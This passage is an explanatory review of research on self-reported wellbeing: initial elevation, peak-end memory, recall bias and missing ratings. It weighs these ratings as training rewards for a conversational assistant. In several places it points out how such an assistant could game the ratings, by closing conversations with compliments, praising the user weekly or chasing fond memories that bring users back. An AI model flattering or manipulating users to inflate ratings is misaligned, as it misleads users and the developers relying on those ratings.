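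The study shows that people's reports can change over a few days while the thing they are reporting on stays much the same. It doesn't establish how much mood ratings drift, because contentment can't be seen and counted the way minutes of walking can.

### Why the first answers tend to be higher

For more than 50 years, researchers have noticed that people report fewer symptoms in the second survey than in the first. This pattern is called initial elevation when early reports are higher than later ones with no apparent change in the thing reported. An actual change is hard to rule out, because people may join a study when they feel bad and recover on their own, or the most distressed may drop out.

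Staggered start dates solve this problem. Researchers recruit everyone at once and randomly choose who starts answering early and who starts late. On the day the late starters first answer, the researchers compare their ratings with those the early starters give that day. Both groups joined under the same conditions and have lived through the same period, so the main difference is that the early starters have answered before.

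Shrout, Stadler and colleagues (2018), in *Initial Elevation Bias in Subjective Reports*, varied when people first answered. They studied law graduates preparing for the American bar examination, along with their partners. Most of the couples (393) filled in a diary twice a day from 35 days before the exam until a week after it. Smaller groups first answered two weeks before the exam, one day before it or one week after it.

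A week after the exam, anxiety had fallen to a low level among graduates who had kept the diary all along. Graduates answering for the first time, most of them on holiday by then, reported much more anxiety, by 0.84 standard deviations in the morning and 0.58 in the evening. Since there was little reason to be anxious that week, this is the study's best evidence that the first answers are too high, rather than the later ones too low. However, the group included only 34 couples, and the effect did not appear in every comparison. First-time and experienced respondents among the graduates reported similar anxiety on the eve of the exam, and the first-time respondents did not report feeling more vigorous on any of the three days.

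A second experiment had 246 college students start their diaries on one of seven days before a science exam. First-time answers were again higher for morning anxiety, by 0.56 standard deviations, but not for evening anxiety. This time they were also higher for evening vigour, by 0.38 standard deviations.

Anvari, Efendic and colleagues (2023), in *Bias in Self-Reports*, repeated the test with people from Prolific, an online service that recruits study participants. In their first experiment, with 1,856 people, one group completed a short survey on a Tuesday and again on the Wednesday, and the other completed it only on the Wednesday. That Wednesday, the newcomers rated their anxiety at 2.36 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.02 among those who had also answered the day before. On a scale from 0 to 100, the difference is 8.5 points. Newcomers also scored 5 points higher on a longer list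 of negative feelings and almost 3 points higher on a list of positive ones.

People probably give stronger answers, both positive and negative, when a questionnaire is new to them, since it would be odd for newcomers to be in both a worse and a better mood than everyone else. Blozis (2024), in *First-interview response patterns of intensive longitudinal psychological and health data*, found a similar combination in three rounds of telephone diaries in the United States. People were much more likely to report pain and fatigue on the first day than on the same weekday a week later, and their positive feelings were also slightly higher, by 1 to 2 points out of 100. The study had no staggered start dates, but the pattern returned when people from the first round took part again about a decade later. This suggests that a user who comes back to an assistant after a long break could show it again.

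Nobody has established what causes initial elevation. Perhaps filling in a survey calms people, in which case the change in their feelings is real. Anvari and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, where the early starters answered questions about serenity on the first day but none from the anxiety scale. If the first survey had calmed them, they should have reported less anxiety and more serenity than the newcomers on the second day, but they did neither. This is good evidence that filling in a survey does not in itself calm people, though answering questions about anxiety might.

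Shrout and colleagues also asked students about their roommates' distress. These reports showed the same initial elevation, although a roommate's feelings shouldn't change because someone else has filled in a form. Anvari and colleagues object that people partly judge others by how they feel themselves. Shrout and colleagues then considered whether people treat a series of surveys as a conversation, mentioning everything relevant at first and only what is new later. When the researchers presented a two-week diary as two unrelated one-week studies, the results did not support this explanation.

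Several studies have found no initial elevation. Anvari and colleagues discuss a diary experiment with more than 1,200 women in Germany, and an analysis of several experience-sampling studies that found little consistent evidence of it. They point out that some of the women in the diary experiment had already been answering other questions for days. The experience-sampling studies followed the same people over time without staggering their start dates, so real events could have masked the effect.

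Eisele and colleagues did not find higher ratings of feelings on the first day or in answers to the first request. Haslbeck and colleagues found no elevation with either sliders or seven-point scales in their experiment comparing the two. Neither team compared students randomly assigned to start early with students assigned to start late. In both studies, the students had completed questionnaires about symptoms before the first rating request, and those in Haslbeck and colleagues' study had answered 74 questions. Any elevation may have been confined to those questionnaires, as Eisele and colleagues note about their own study. If so, letting people practise before their ratings are used would remove most of the problem.

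The form of the question may also matter. Shrout and colleagues asked about pleasant and unpleasant feelings separately, as did Anvari and colleagues. On a single slider from "very bad" to "very good", stronger answers of both kinds could partly cancel out. Ottenstein and colleagues found no trend on a mood scale from unpleasant to pleasant, though they tested for a steady change over the week rather than a high first day.

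### How a new assistant gets undeserved credit

Suppose a company asks new users to rate their anxiety before they first use an assistant and again the next day. If they answer like the participants in Anvari and colleagues' first experiment, their average anxiety rating will fall from 2.36 to 2.02. The company could announce a 14% reduction in anxiety after one day, even if the assistant had done nothing.

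The effect is smaller for questionnaires about the past two weeks. In a third experiment by Anvari and colleagues, with 1,550 people, those who had completed such questionnaires two weeks earlier scored 8% lower on depression and 7% lower on anxiety than people answering for the first time. In the StayWell trial of text messages, depression and anxiety scores fell by about a quarter. If initial elevation was as large there, it accounts for less than a third of the fall. Much of the rest could be because people joined when they felt at their worst and would have recovered anyway.

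Initial elevation may also explain why depression scores fell across the whole sample in the experiment by De Vuyst and colleagues. The size of the fall did not differ significantly among the three groups, even though one had spent the week rating thirst and itches, so thinking about emotions several times a day is unlikely to have caused it. However, all three groups had completed the same depression questionnaire before.

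If the company asks about happiness instead, ratings that start a little too high will fall, so a useful assistant may appear to have no effect, or its benefit may seem to fade.

### Drift that cancels and drift that remains

A comparison between two styles is safer than a comparison between before and after. The difference between the average ratings has two parts, apart from noise:

warm rating − frank rating = b × (feeling under warm − feeling under frank) + (drift under warm − drift under frank)

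If the user's ratings drop by 5 points after the first few days regardless of which style the assistant uses, the second bracket is zero, and initial elevation, boredom and growing familiarity with the slider do no harm.

Inflated early ratings matter if the assistant learns as it goes and uses one style more often in the early days. Suppose the warm style leads in the first week and the frank style in the second, and the assistant uses the leading style in 28 of each week's 35 blocks. The two styles make the user feel equally good, but all her ratings in the first week are 2 points too high. This raises the warm style's overall average by 1.6 points and the frank style's by only 0.4, so the warm style appears better by 1.2 points, about half the size of a plausible real effect. Comparing the styles within each week before combining the weeks would remove the error.

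A change in b, the factor that links ratings to feelings, does not cancel, but it is less harmful. In the study by Eisele and colleagues, the variance of each student's positive ratings shrank by 26% over two weeks, so the typical distance from the average shrank by 14%. If the students' feelings varied as much as before and they only used less of the scale, a real difference of 3 points between styles would show up as 2.6, and the better style would still get the higher ratings. Careless answering could also narrow the range of ratings, and that would be worse because it removes information.

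Drift is dangerous when it depends on what the assistant does. In the equation for a rating, this drift is a slow reporting shift. In an experiment by Levari (2018), people judged whether dots were blue, and as blue dots became rarer, they began to count dots as blue that they had previously excluded. If an assistant helps a user avoid serious quarrels, she may similarly begin to count small irritations as bad moments, and her ratings would then understate how much the assistant had helped. An assistant that persuades her to expect less from an ordinary day could instead lead her to give higher ratings for the same feeling. Because judging dots is very different from judging moods, the experiment shows only that standards can shift in this way.

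Whether a randomised comparison removes this drift depends on what the developers randomise. If one user gets both styles in randomly chosen blocks, she judges both by the same standards, so a slow change in her standards cancels out, even if only the warm style caused it. A quick change in how she reports her feelings, such as giving a more generous rating just after a kind conversation, does not cancel out.

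Developers could instead give half of their users only the warm style for several months and the other half only the frank style. Each group would then develop its own standards, and any difference between those standards would become part of the measured effect. Random blocks avoid this problem, but they also cancel real effects that last for weeks, such as better sleep after frank advice. They therefore suit effects that pass within hours. To find effects that build up over months, developers need separate groups and another way to rule out a difference in standards.

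The effect of asking can also depend on the assistant's style. A rating request may make a user brood after a frank talk about money but not after a warm chat. Her low rating after the frank talk would be accurate, but the request would have caused part of the low feeling. A reward model trained on such ratings would steer the assistant away from frankness even when no request follows and that harm would not occur.

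### When asking really helps

Reactivity may sometimes be welcome. If regular questions make a person feel better, her higher ratings reflect a real improvement, which was the purpose. Exercise programmes ask people to record their activity because recording it can encourage them to do more. Ottenstein and colleagues suggest that therapists could use repeated mood questions to increase emotional clarity, which tends to be low in people with depression. De Vuyst and colleagues cite two studies in which patients' depressive symptoms fell while they reported regularly on their pain or mood, but neither study had a comparison group that reported equally often on something unemotional.

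The reply is right that if asking helps the user, the benefit is real, and we shouldn't take it away from her just because it complicates the statistics. But the benefit comes from the rating requests. In the running example, both styles come with five requests a day, so this benefit is no reason to prefer either style. The company also couldn't count it as an effect of the assistant's conversation, since a plain app that asked the same question might help her as much.

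To separate the effect of the assistant from the effect of asking, a trial would need three groups: people who get the assistant and the requests, people who get only the requests, and people who get neither until a final survey. The difference between the first two groups is the effect of the assistant, and the difference between the last two should be the effect of asking. But initial elevation biases the second comparison. People in the last group answer for the first time at the end, so they are likely to report more distress than they would if they had answered before. The requests will then seem to have relieved distress even if they did nothing.

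Shrout and colleagues and Anvari and colleagues read the staggered-start comparison as showing that first answers are too high, but someone who believes in mood tracking could read the same numbers as showing that tracking works. The serenity experiment is evidence against the second reading, but it covered only one earlier survey, taken the day before. Settling the question over several months would require an outcome that doesn't depend on people's answers, such as sleep recorded by a device or days missed at work.

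## Should the target be felt, remembered or overall wellbeing?

A company with perfectly accurate momentary ratings would still have to decide what its assistant should improve. It might want users to feel good as much of the time as possible, to look back on their weeks with pleasure, or to think that their lives are going well. These usually go together, but training on one of them rewards whatever raises it, even when the others fall.

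The psychologist Daniel Kahneman defined felt wellbeing as the sum of a person's momentary feelings over time. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) illustrate this with a series of painful daily injections, where nine injections are worse than seven by the pain of the two extra ones.

felt wellbeing = sum of (feeling at each moment × how long it lasts)

Feelings better than neutral add to the sum and feelings worse than neutral subtract from it. A slider from 0 to 100 has no negative numbers, so a program that added up the ratings would count an extra hour of misery at 20 as a gain. It would first have to subtract from each rating the one the user gives when she feels neither good nor bad, which is the constant a in the equation for a rating.

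Remembered wellbeing is a person's later judgement of a period, such as her answer to "How was your week?" An overall life evaluation is her judgement of her life as a whole, such as how satisfied she is with it these days. She may base it partly on how she usually feels and partly on her work, her friendships and what she still hopes to do.

Kahneman associated felt and remembered wellbeing with two selves. As *All's Bad That Ends Bad* (Müller, Witteman and colleagues, 2019) summarises his view, an "experiencing self" lives through events, while a "remembering self" evaluates them and makes the choices. Experiments with pain show how much felt and remembered experience can differ.

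### A painful episode with a better ending

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 male students to hold a hand in cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14 °C. The long trial used the other hand and began with the same 60 seconds, then continued for another 30 while the water warmed to about 15 °C. The warmer water still hurt, but distinctly less for most students. About seven minutes after the second trial, the students had to choose which one to repeat, and 22 of the 32 (69%) chose the long one.

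The long trial contained all the pain of the short one plus some more, so nobody who wanted to minimise pain should have chosen it. During both trials, the students rated their discomfort on a meter from 0 to 14. The rating was about 8.4 after a minute in each trial and fell by an average of 2.65 points in the extra half-minute of the long one. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial. Of the other 11, who had felt little or no improvement, six chose the short trial and five chose the long one.

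About half the students knew the long trial was longer, but their judgements of duration had little to do with their choices. Kahneman and colleagues call the preference for the long trial a mistake. They doubt that anyone who had just spent a minute in the water would choose another half-minute in slightly warmer water over a dry towel.

The results fit the peak-end rule, which says that people judge a past episode by roughly the average of how they felt at its most intense moment and at its end. They also illustrate duration neglect, the finding that an episode's length has little effect on how people judge it afterwards.

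Suppose a patient rates her pain at equal intervals during a medical procedure, giving 2, 5 and 8. In a second version, the procedure continues for two more intervals, and she rates her pain 4 and 1.

| Procedure | Total pain | Peak | End | Peak-end average | Plain average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4, 1 | 20 | 8 | 1 | 4.5 | 4 |

The longer procedure involves a third more pain, but the peak-end rule predicts that people will remember it as much milder. Kahneman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people judged another person's discomfort from such series of numbers, and rated 2, 5, 8, 4 as much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8.

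The plain average is also lower in the longer procedure. People who prefer the longer procedure are neglecting duration, but they may be judging by the average of the whole episode rather than by its peak and end.

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested whether doctors could make use of the effect. They studied 682 patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. For a randomly chosen half, the doctor left the tip of the tube resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Patients rated their pain from 0 to 10 every minute. Pain in the last three minutes averaged 1.7 with the extra time and 2.5 without it. Afterwards, patients who had the extra time rated their total discomfort at 4.4 out of 10, compared with 4.9 for the others.

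The trial is good evidence that a better ending improves the memory of a real medical procedure, but it does not show that one group suffered more and remembered less pain. The extended procedures lasted less than a minute longer on average, and the average pain during them was slightly lower (3.5 against 3.7). Multiplying average pain by average duration gives practically the same total for both groups, about 97 for the extended group and 99 for the other.

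The patients' remembered discomfort also correlated more strongly with average pain (0.56) than with either the worst pain (0.44) or pain in the final minutes (0.33) alone. Its correlation with duration was only 0.10.

Endings can affect the memory of fear as well. Müller and colleagues showed 64 women a scene from a horror film. For half of them, the scene stopped at the most frightening moment, and for the others it continued for three more minutes that were moderately frightening. At least 20 minutes later, the first group rated the scene 85.5 out of 100 for frightfulness and the second group rated it 74.7.

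### Where the average predicts memory better

The peak-end rule has predicted well how people later judge an episode. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak-end average and these judgements, while duration had practically no effect. But the average of people's feelings over the whole episode predicted their judgements about as well. The two averages are hard to separate because the worst and last moments are part of the overall average, and an episode with a terrible peak tends to be bad in general.

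People's ratings of a whole day seem to depend more on their average feeling than on how the day ended. Miron-Shatz (2009), in *Evaluating multiepisode events*, analysed reports from about 2,400 people in the United States, France and Denmark, who divided the previous day into episodes and reported how they had felt in each. Their average feeling, weighted by episode length, best predicted their rating of the whole day, and the day's ending made no difference. A moment that they themselves described as awful did lower the rating. However, participants reconstructed their feelings a day later, so a general impression of the day may have influenced both sets of answers and inflated the correlation between them.

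Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, review other limits of the rule. In a study of holidays lasting 2 to 16 days, average happiness was the best predictor of remembered happiness, both immediately afterwards and a month later. Another study found that the influence of the peak and the end weakened somewhere between three and seven weeks after the event. Evidence from pleasant experiences is also thinner than evidence from painful ones. Mah and Bernstein (2019), for example, found little sign of the rule when they repeated an earlier experiment on small, simple pleasures with children and adults.

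Most of what an assistant could affect is ordinary life, which has no sharp peak or clear ending, so a user's memory of a day will probably reflect how she felt on average. But a single conversation, like a colonoscopy, has a definite end and sometimes a painful moment, and many products ask for a rating as soon as it is over.

Developers could easily mistake answers to "How was this conversation?" for momentary ratings because they arrive within seconds. These answers are based on memory, even if a very fresh one, so a developer who wants to measure present feeling needs a question like "How do you feel right now?" An assistant that learned from ratings of whole conversations could raise them by ending each conversation with a compliment, without improving anything earlier. Asking how users feel right now has a similar weakness if the question always comes at the end, which requesting ratings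 at random moments avoids.

### Longer memories and beliefs about oneself

People who look back over months can't average their feelings, because they have forgotten most of them. This produces another form of recall bias, a systematic difference between how people remember a period and how they rated it at the time. *Belief and Feeling* (Robinson and Clore, 2002) proposes an accessibility model, in which people answer a question about their emotions with the most specific information they can still reach. They use the feeling itself when asked about the present, and memories of particular episodes when asked about the recent past. When those memories have faded, they turn to general beliefs, such as "summer is a happy time" or "I'm a cheerful person".

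Response times can help test this account. If people add up episodes, they should take longer to judge longer periods, which contain more episodes. *Belief and Feeling in Self-reports of Emotion* (Robinson and Barrett, 2009) reports that this happened in earlier experiments for periods of up to a few weeks. Beyond that, people answered slightly faster as the period grew, and they judged the last few years about as quickly as the last few months. This suggests that for longer periods they were consulting a belief they already held rather than searching through episodes.

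Robinson and Barrett then tested whether such beliefs affect people's answers, in three experiments with 150 participants in all. When people rated their emotions over a long period, those with high self-esteem reported more positive and fewer negative emotions, especially when they answered quickly. This pattern did not appear when they rated their emotions "right now". The researchers measured the speed of the answers rather than controlling it, so something else about the quick answers could explain their stronger link to self-esteem. Still, the model predicts this difference between the two periods.

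A direct test compares what people recall with what they reported at the time. *Misremembering Solitude* (Lay, Ho and colleagues, 2024) asked 319 adults in the United Kingdom and Hong Kong to rate their feelings on scales from 0 to 10, five times a day for a week. They then estimated how they had felt on average that week.

| Feelings | Average at the time | Average recalled |
| --- | --- | --- |
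| Happy, energised | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Calm, relaxed | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Irritated, anxious | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Lonely, tired | 3.8 | 4.2 |

People remembered being happier, but also more irritated and anxious, than they had reported at the time. The largest gap, for irritation and anxiety, is equivalent to 5 points on a 0–100 scale, twice the 2.5-point effect of an assistant's style assumed in the earlier calculations.

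The errors also matched how people saw themselves. Participants who said they spent time alone because they enjoyed it tended to overestimate how good they had felt when alone. Those who were alone because they felt uncomfortable or unwelcome with others overestimated how lonely they had been. Lay and colleagues accounted for each person's strongest feelings and their feelings on the last day, so the peak-end rule is unlikely to explain this pattern.

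Even a memory of the same day can be biased. In Mill, Realo and Allik (2016), *Retrospective Ratings of Emotions*, 110 Estonian students and older adults rated their emotions seven times a day for two weeks and looked back each evening. People who were tired in the evening remembered more negative emotion and less happiness than their ratings during the day predicted. When they looked back over the whole two weeks, their personality biased their answers instead. Mill and colleagues also cite studies in which people remembered their emotions quite accurately after 90 days and after a year, so recall is still informative despite its biases.

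A constant recall bias would cancel out in a comparison between two styles. People's stable beliefs about how they usually feel are a bigger problem, because they can make even momentary ratings respond too weakly to changes in feeling. The problem should be worse for answers about several months, which may reflect little besides those beliefs.

### What speaks for each target

Momentary ratings avoid most problems with recall, because users report how they feel now. Ratings taken throughout the day also reflect how long a feeling lasts. A worry that spoils three afternoons in a week will affect about three times as many ratings as one that spoils a single afternoon, although the user may remember both weeks as equally bad.

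A different advantage of remembered wellbeing is that people act on it. *What to Do on Spring Break?* (Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues, 2003) followed 41 American students before, during and after a holiday of 4 to 11 days. During the holiday, the students received seven prompts a day on pocket computers to report how they felt and whether they were enjoying the break. Four weeks after the holiday, they recalled the experience, and a week later they said whether they would take the same holiday again.

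Students who had enjoyed the holiday more at the time wanted to repeat it more. But once the analysis included what they remembered, neither their momentary ratings nor their earlier expectations improved the prediction. This is surprising because the momentary score averaged dozens of answers, which made it much more reliable than a single memory. Like Lay and colleagues' participants, the students remembered both more positive and more negative feeling than they had reported at the time. Wirtz and colleagues suspect that people forget the many neutral moments between the notable ones.

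The study was small and measured what students wished to do, not whether they booked a trip. The students also reported their memory of the trip and their wish within about a week of each other, so a passing mood or a favourite story about the trip could have influenced both.

The finding also doesn't mean that memory is the better measure of how good a holiday was. The students in the cold-water experiment chose according to their memories too, and as a result they chose more pain. And if people repeat what they remember fondly, a company's assistant that learns to leave good memories will also learn to bring users back, which would be good for the company's revenue whether or not the conversations had done the users any good.

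An overall evaluation can capture things that a momentary rating misses. Someone who is bringing up a small child while training as a nurse may feel tired and harassed most of the times her phone prompts her to rate how she feels right now, but still judge that her life is going well because she is doing what she wants to do.

Overall judgements have some validity, since the satisfaction ratings that Kaiser and Oswald analysed predicted what people later did. Wirtz and colleagues' questions also included an overall judgement ("I was satisfied with this vacation"), and answers given from memory predicted the wish to return better than answers given in the moment. But neither study compared evaluations of a whole life with momentary feelings, so they support overall judgements only indirectly.

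The breadth of life satisfaction also makes it hard to tell what caused a change. A user's satisfaction with her life may rise because she was promoted or because she has stopped expecting a promotion.

### Can effort that feels bad be good for a person?

People also disagree about what wellbeing is, so better measurement will not settle which target is right. Hedonism is the view that a person's life goes well for her to the extent that she feels good rather than bad. On this view, felt wellbeing is what matters, and memories and evaluations are useful only as evidence of it or as causes of later feelings.

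One objection to targeting felt wellbeing is that much of what people value feels bad while they do it. Writing a book, caring for a dying parent and learning to walk again after an accident can involve months of frustration. Few people would say afterwards that they would have been better off watching television, even if it would have felt better at the time.

A hedonist can reply that the sum of feelings has to cover a whole life, so months of painful exercises are worth it if they lead to decades of walking. The hedonist can add that pride, love and a sense of purpose are feelings too. If a slider from "very bad" to "very good" misses them, the question is too crude, but hedonism could still be true. And some sacrifices may be admirable because they help other people, without being good for the person who makes them.

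This reply deals with most everyday examples, but it is less convincing when the good feelings never come. A woman might spend ten miserable years on a novel and die the week before it is published to great acclaim. Those who think that achievement or the fulfilment of one's aims is good in itself will say that the book's success made her life better. The hedonist has to say that it made no difference to how well her life went for her, because it never affected how she felt. People who find that answer absurd have reason to reject hedonism, but others find it correct, and no experiment could show who is right.

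Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asks whether doctors should prolong a painful procedure if a milder ending would lead patients to remember the whole as less bad. A hedonist can approve of this under some conditions, because remembering is itself an experience. In the worked example, the longer procedure adds 5 units of pain. If the milder memory spares the patient more than 5 units of dread before her next appointment, the sum of her feelings is better than it would have been with the shorter procedure.

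She may also benefit if the milder memory makes her return for an examination she needs. In the colonoscopy trial, 64% of patients who ranked the procedure as the least unpleasant in a list of bad experiences came back over the following years, compared with 45% of those who ranked it as the worst. But the gentler ending itself raised the return rate only slightly, to 53% from 48% without it, and the difference was statistically significant only after adjustment for the patients' medical history and findings.

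Developers don't have to settle the philosophical dispute before they build anything, but they take a side in it when they choose a reward. An achievement that the user never feels good about adds nothing to a reward based on momentary ratings, and an hour of pain relief adds nothing to a reward based on life evaluations if it leaves her opinion of her life unchanged.

### A hard conversation with a friend

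The choice of target can reverse what an assistant learns. Suppose the user in the running example has lent a close friend money, he hasn't mentioned it for a year, and she has begun to avoid him. She tells the assistant about this at noon. If it responds in its warm style, it reassures her that the matter can wait, and she puts it off. If it responds in its frank style, it points out that she is losing a friend over this and helps her plan what to say, and she talks to him that afternoon. The conversation is painful but goes well.

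The next table gives invented figures for how her feelings would differ from her usual level, in points on the slider. As before, each day has five three-hour blocks.

| Block | Warm style, she waits | Frank style, she talks to him |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Talk with the assistant | +6 | −8 |
| Next block | −1 | −20 |
| The one after | −1 | +5 |
| Each later block | −1 | +1 |

An assistant that credits each rating only to the style it used in that block will learn to be warm, because the warm talk scores 14 points more than the frank one. The conversation with the friend may count against the warm style if the assistant is using it by then. The small daily benefit that follows will be divided between both styles, so it won't teach the assistant which one is better.

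Yet the frank style is better for felt wellbeing. Its total overtakes the warm style's after a little more than three days. After two weeks, or 70 blocks, the warm style has a total of −63 and the frank style +44. Momentary ratings do record this later benefit, but the assistant learns the wrong thing because it stops counting them after three hours.

Counting for two weeks would be slow because the totals differ by only about 1.5 points per block. With the earlier assumptions about noise (a standard deviation of 18 points and a correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring ratings), an assistant would need about 60 such situations under each style to detect this difference reliably. At one every two weeks, this would take more than four years. Developers would have to learn from many users at once, perhaps by asking follow-up questions some time after a conversation, and would then face the problem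 that people use the slider differently.

What an assistant would learn from remembered wellbeing depends on when the user looks back. If it asks that evening how her day was, her answer will probably follow the day's average. With an ordinary morning, that average is 4.4 points below her usual level in the frank case and 0.6 above it in the warm case, so the warm style again scores higher. If the assistant asks about the conversation with her friend, the end may count for more. A cheerful chat afterwards could then improve her memory of the conversation, much as the last minutes of the longer colonoscopy did for patients, and the assistant would learn to provide one. That might be kind if she needed to have the conversation, but the assistant would not learn whether she did.

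Two months later, the user may well rate the frank style higher. She has forgotten most of the afternoon, and when she thinks about the friendship she remembers that they sorted things out. She may also now see herself as someone who faces problems. However, an assistant could encourage the same belief by telling her every week what a loyal and patient friend she is, even if she and her friend had never talked. Ratings that depend on her beliefs about herself would reward both the frank style and the weekly praise.

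An overall life evaluation comes closest to what the user would probably say was at stake, a friendship that matters to her. If she judges her life partly by her friendships, the frank style should raise her evaluation even if the pleasant and unpleasant feelings exactly cancel out. But one conversation changes that evaluation very little. If it raises her life satisfaction by 2 points out of 100, and her answers vary by 10 points from month to month for other reasons, detecting the difference would take about 390 answers for each of the two styles. At one answer a month, she would need 65 years to give them.

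A company could instead ask many people once each. If their satisfaction scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, it would need about 1,570 users with each style, all facing a decision of this kind. A large company could do this to check whether a finished assistant does people good, for example in a trial lasting weeks or months. But the results would provide far too little information to teach an assistant what to say to a particular woman about her friend.

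## Which moments go unrated, and which answers are careless?

An assistant can learn only from the requests that users answer, whichever kind of wellbeing the company chooses as its target. The user in the running example missed the request at 12:15 because she was in a meeting. On another day she might ignore the phone because she is upset, or move the slider without thinking about how she feels. The company can see when a rating is missing, but it can't tell from the number alone whether a rating was careless.

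### How many requests people answer

People in experience-sampling studies answer roughly three quarters of the requests. *Mapping Methodological Variation in Experience-Sampling Research From Design to Data Analysis* (Peeters, Van Den Noortgate and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 162 recent studies and found a median response rate of 76.7%, ranging from 21% to 97%. *Participant Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment in Movement Behavior Research* covered 48 studies of adolescents and young adults and found an average of 81%, or 77% where people received several requests a day.

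These averages overstate how often people respond, because almost half the studies that Peeters and colleagues reviewed left out participants who had answered too few requests, typically fewer than a third. They also exclude people who never joined. *Adherence to ecological momentary assessment studies in children and adolescents with psychopathology* cites an earlier meta-analysis in which 53% of the people recruited agreed to enrol, and 19% of participants later dropped out.

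Response rates also tend to fall over time. Howard and Lamb (2023) sent 182 surveys to 196 students over 14 weeks, and the share answered fell gradually from 88.9% to 70% (*Compliance Trends in a 14-Week Ecological Momentary Assessment Study*). The decline was much steeper in a study described in *Use of Electronic Ecological Momentary Assessment Methodologies*, where people answered 40.1% of requests in the first week and 19.1% in the third.

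People might answer even fewer requests from a product they use for years without payment. Half the studies in Peeters and colleagues' review lasted ten days or less, and the longest lasted 90. About two thirds offered money, and only four of the 162 reported giving participants nothing. The earlier estimate of 406 days for comparing two styles assumed that the user answered four of five daily requests, or 80%. If the user answered only 40%, the comparison would take 813 days.

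### When silence depends on the feeling

A low response rate slows learning, but it biases the result only if the unrated moments differ from the rated ones. Statisticians distinguish three cases. In the first, ratings are "missing completely at random", as when the app sometimes crashes for no particular reason, and the remaining ratings still represent the whole day fairly.

Ratings are called "missing at random" when other recorded information fully explains the pattern of gaps. Suppose the user often ignores requests on weekday mornings, when her mood is low, but the mornings she skips are no worse than the mornings she rates. The assistant records the time of each request, so it can compare weekday mornings only with each other and avoid the bias.

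If she ignores requests because she is upset, and nothing else on record reveals that she is upset, the ratings are "missing not at random". The information needed to correct the average is then in the ratings she didn't give. The size of the error follows from simple arithmetic:

bias in the average = share of ratings missing × (average of rated moments − average of unrated moments)

Suppose the user answers 90% of rating requests when she is her usual self but only 40% when she is upset. Suppose also that the frank style upsets her more often than the warm one but makes the rest of her day slightly better.

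| | Warm style | Frank style |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of moments when she is upset | 20% | 30% |
| Her rating when upset | 35 | 35 |
| Her rating otherwise | 65 | 68 |
| Average over all moments | 59.0 | 58.1 |
| Share of requests answered | 80% | 75% |
| Average of the answers | 62.0 | 62.7 |

The warm style is really better by 0.9 points, but the frank style averages 0.7 points higher in the answers. Both averages are also too high, by 3.0 points for the warm style and 4.6 for the frank one. A company that published these averages would make its assistant look better than it is, especially in the frank style, which upsets her more.

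Missing ratings can bias the average substantially even when the response rate is high. If a user answers 80% of requests and her ratings average 62, the true average could be anywhere from 49.6, if the missing ratings were all 0, to 69.6, if they were all 100. The measured average can also be too low, because she may ignore her phone while enjoying dinner with friends, when her ratings would be high.

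### What people were doing when they missed a request

When people miss a report, researchers don't learn how they felt but can still observe what was happening. In *Eavesdropping on Missing Data*, Sun, Rhemtulla and Vazire (2021) had 228 university students wear a small audio recorder for a week while they received up to four requests to report a day. They coded 46 features of the recordings and tested whether any predicted a missed report. Across 3,678 observations, they found very little evidence that missed reports were related to the things such studies usually measure.

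*Never miss a beep* (Reiter and Schoedel, 2023) used phone sensors to help predict which requests people would answer. The 592 German adults in the study received 26,750 requests and answered 78.2% of them. The researchers used a statistical model to predict each response from up to 402 pieces of information, including personality, location, noise and recent phone use. For a random pair of one answered and one missed request, the model gave the answered one the higher probability about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

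Most of that success came from people's record of answering earlier requests. Without it, the figure fell to 59%. People were somewhat more likely to answer at home and less likely to answer on a train, but removing all information about their physical surroundings lowered the full model's score by less than one percentage point.

This is fairly good news for an assistant that learns separately for each user. A person who answers 60% of requests whatever her mood gives fewer ratings than someone who answers 90%, but her average isn't biased. An assistant that pools ratings across users still has a problem, because the 90% user counts one and a half times as much as the 60% user unless developers weight users equally.

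But neither study rules out the bias in the table. A recorder can pick up an argument but not silent worry, and Sun and colleagues offer their reassurance only for fairly healthy students. In the phone study, requests appeared only when people were already using their phones, so if someone put the phone away for the whole period, the request was never delivered and didn't count as missed. The model's mood information came from the last request the person had answered, possibly hours earlier.

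Many researchers similarly check whether people's earlier answers predict which requests they miss. In *Temporal Dynamics of Internal vs External Entrapment in Suicidal Ideation*, patients starting psychotherapy answered 85% of requests over a week, and their previous suicidal thoughts did not predict whether they missed the next one. The paper concludes that the data were probably missing at random. But if a user is calm at noon, gets upset at three, ignores a request at four and has recovered by six, her noon rating can't predict the missed request. Stone and colleagues make the same objection in their 2022 review, noting that most evidence about mood and missed requests comes from the preceding answers.

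Delayed answers can hide the same selection. The studies that Peeters and colleagues reviewed typically gave people 30 minutes to respond. If the user is upset when the request arrives and answers 25 minutes later, once she has calmed down, the request counts as answered but the bad moment goes unrecorded.

Selection may also be stronger with an assistant than in these studies. An assistant's frankness can annoy a user, whereas the participants had no particular reason to be annoyed with whoever was asking.

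### Fast answers and careless ones

Careless answering means responding without regard to the question, for example by giving the same number every time or tapping at random. About 7–15% of respondents in ordinary online surveys are inattentive, according to Stone and colleagues' 2022 review. Researchers know much less about how common careless answering is in experience sampling. Only 19% of the studies in Peeters and colleagues' review reported checking for it.

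The usual checks flag answers that are implausibly quick or uniform. *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students* recommends flagging a questionnaire if the person took less than one second per question or gave identical answers to questions with opposite meanings. Someone who rates both "calm" and "nervous" at 7 probably hasn't read them. Few individual answers in that study looked careless, but about one participant in six counted as a potential careless responder. Not all of them were necessarily inattentive, because the criteria included having too few valid questionnaires.

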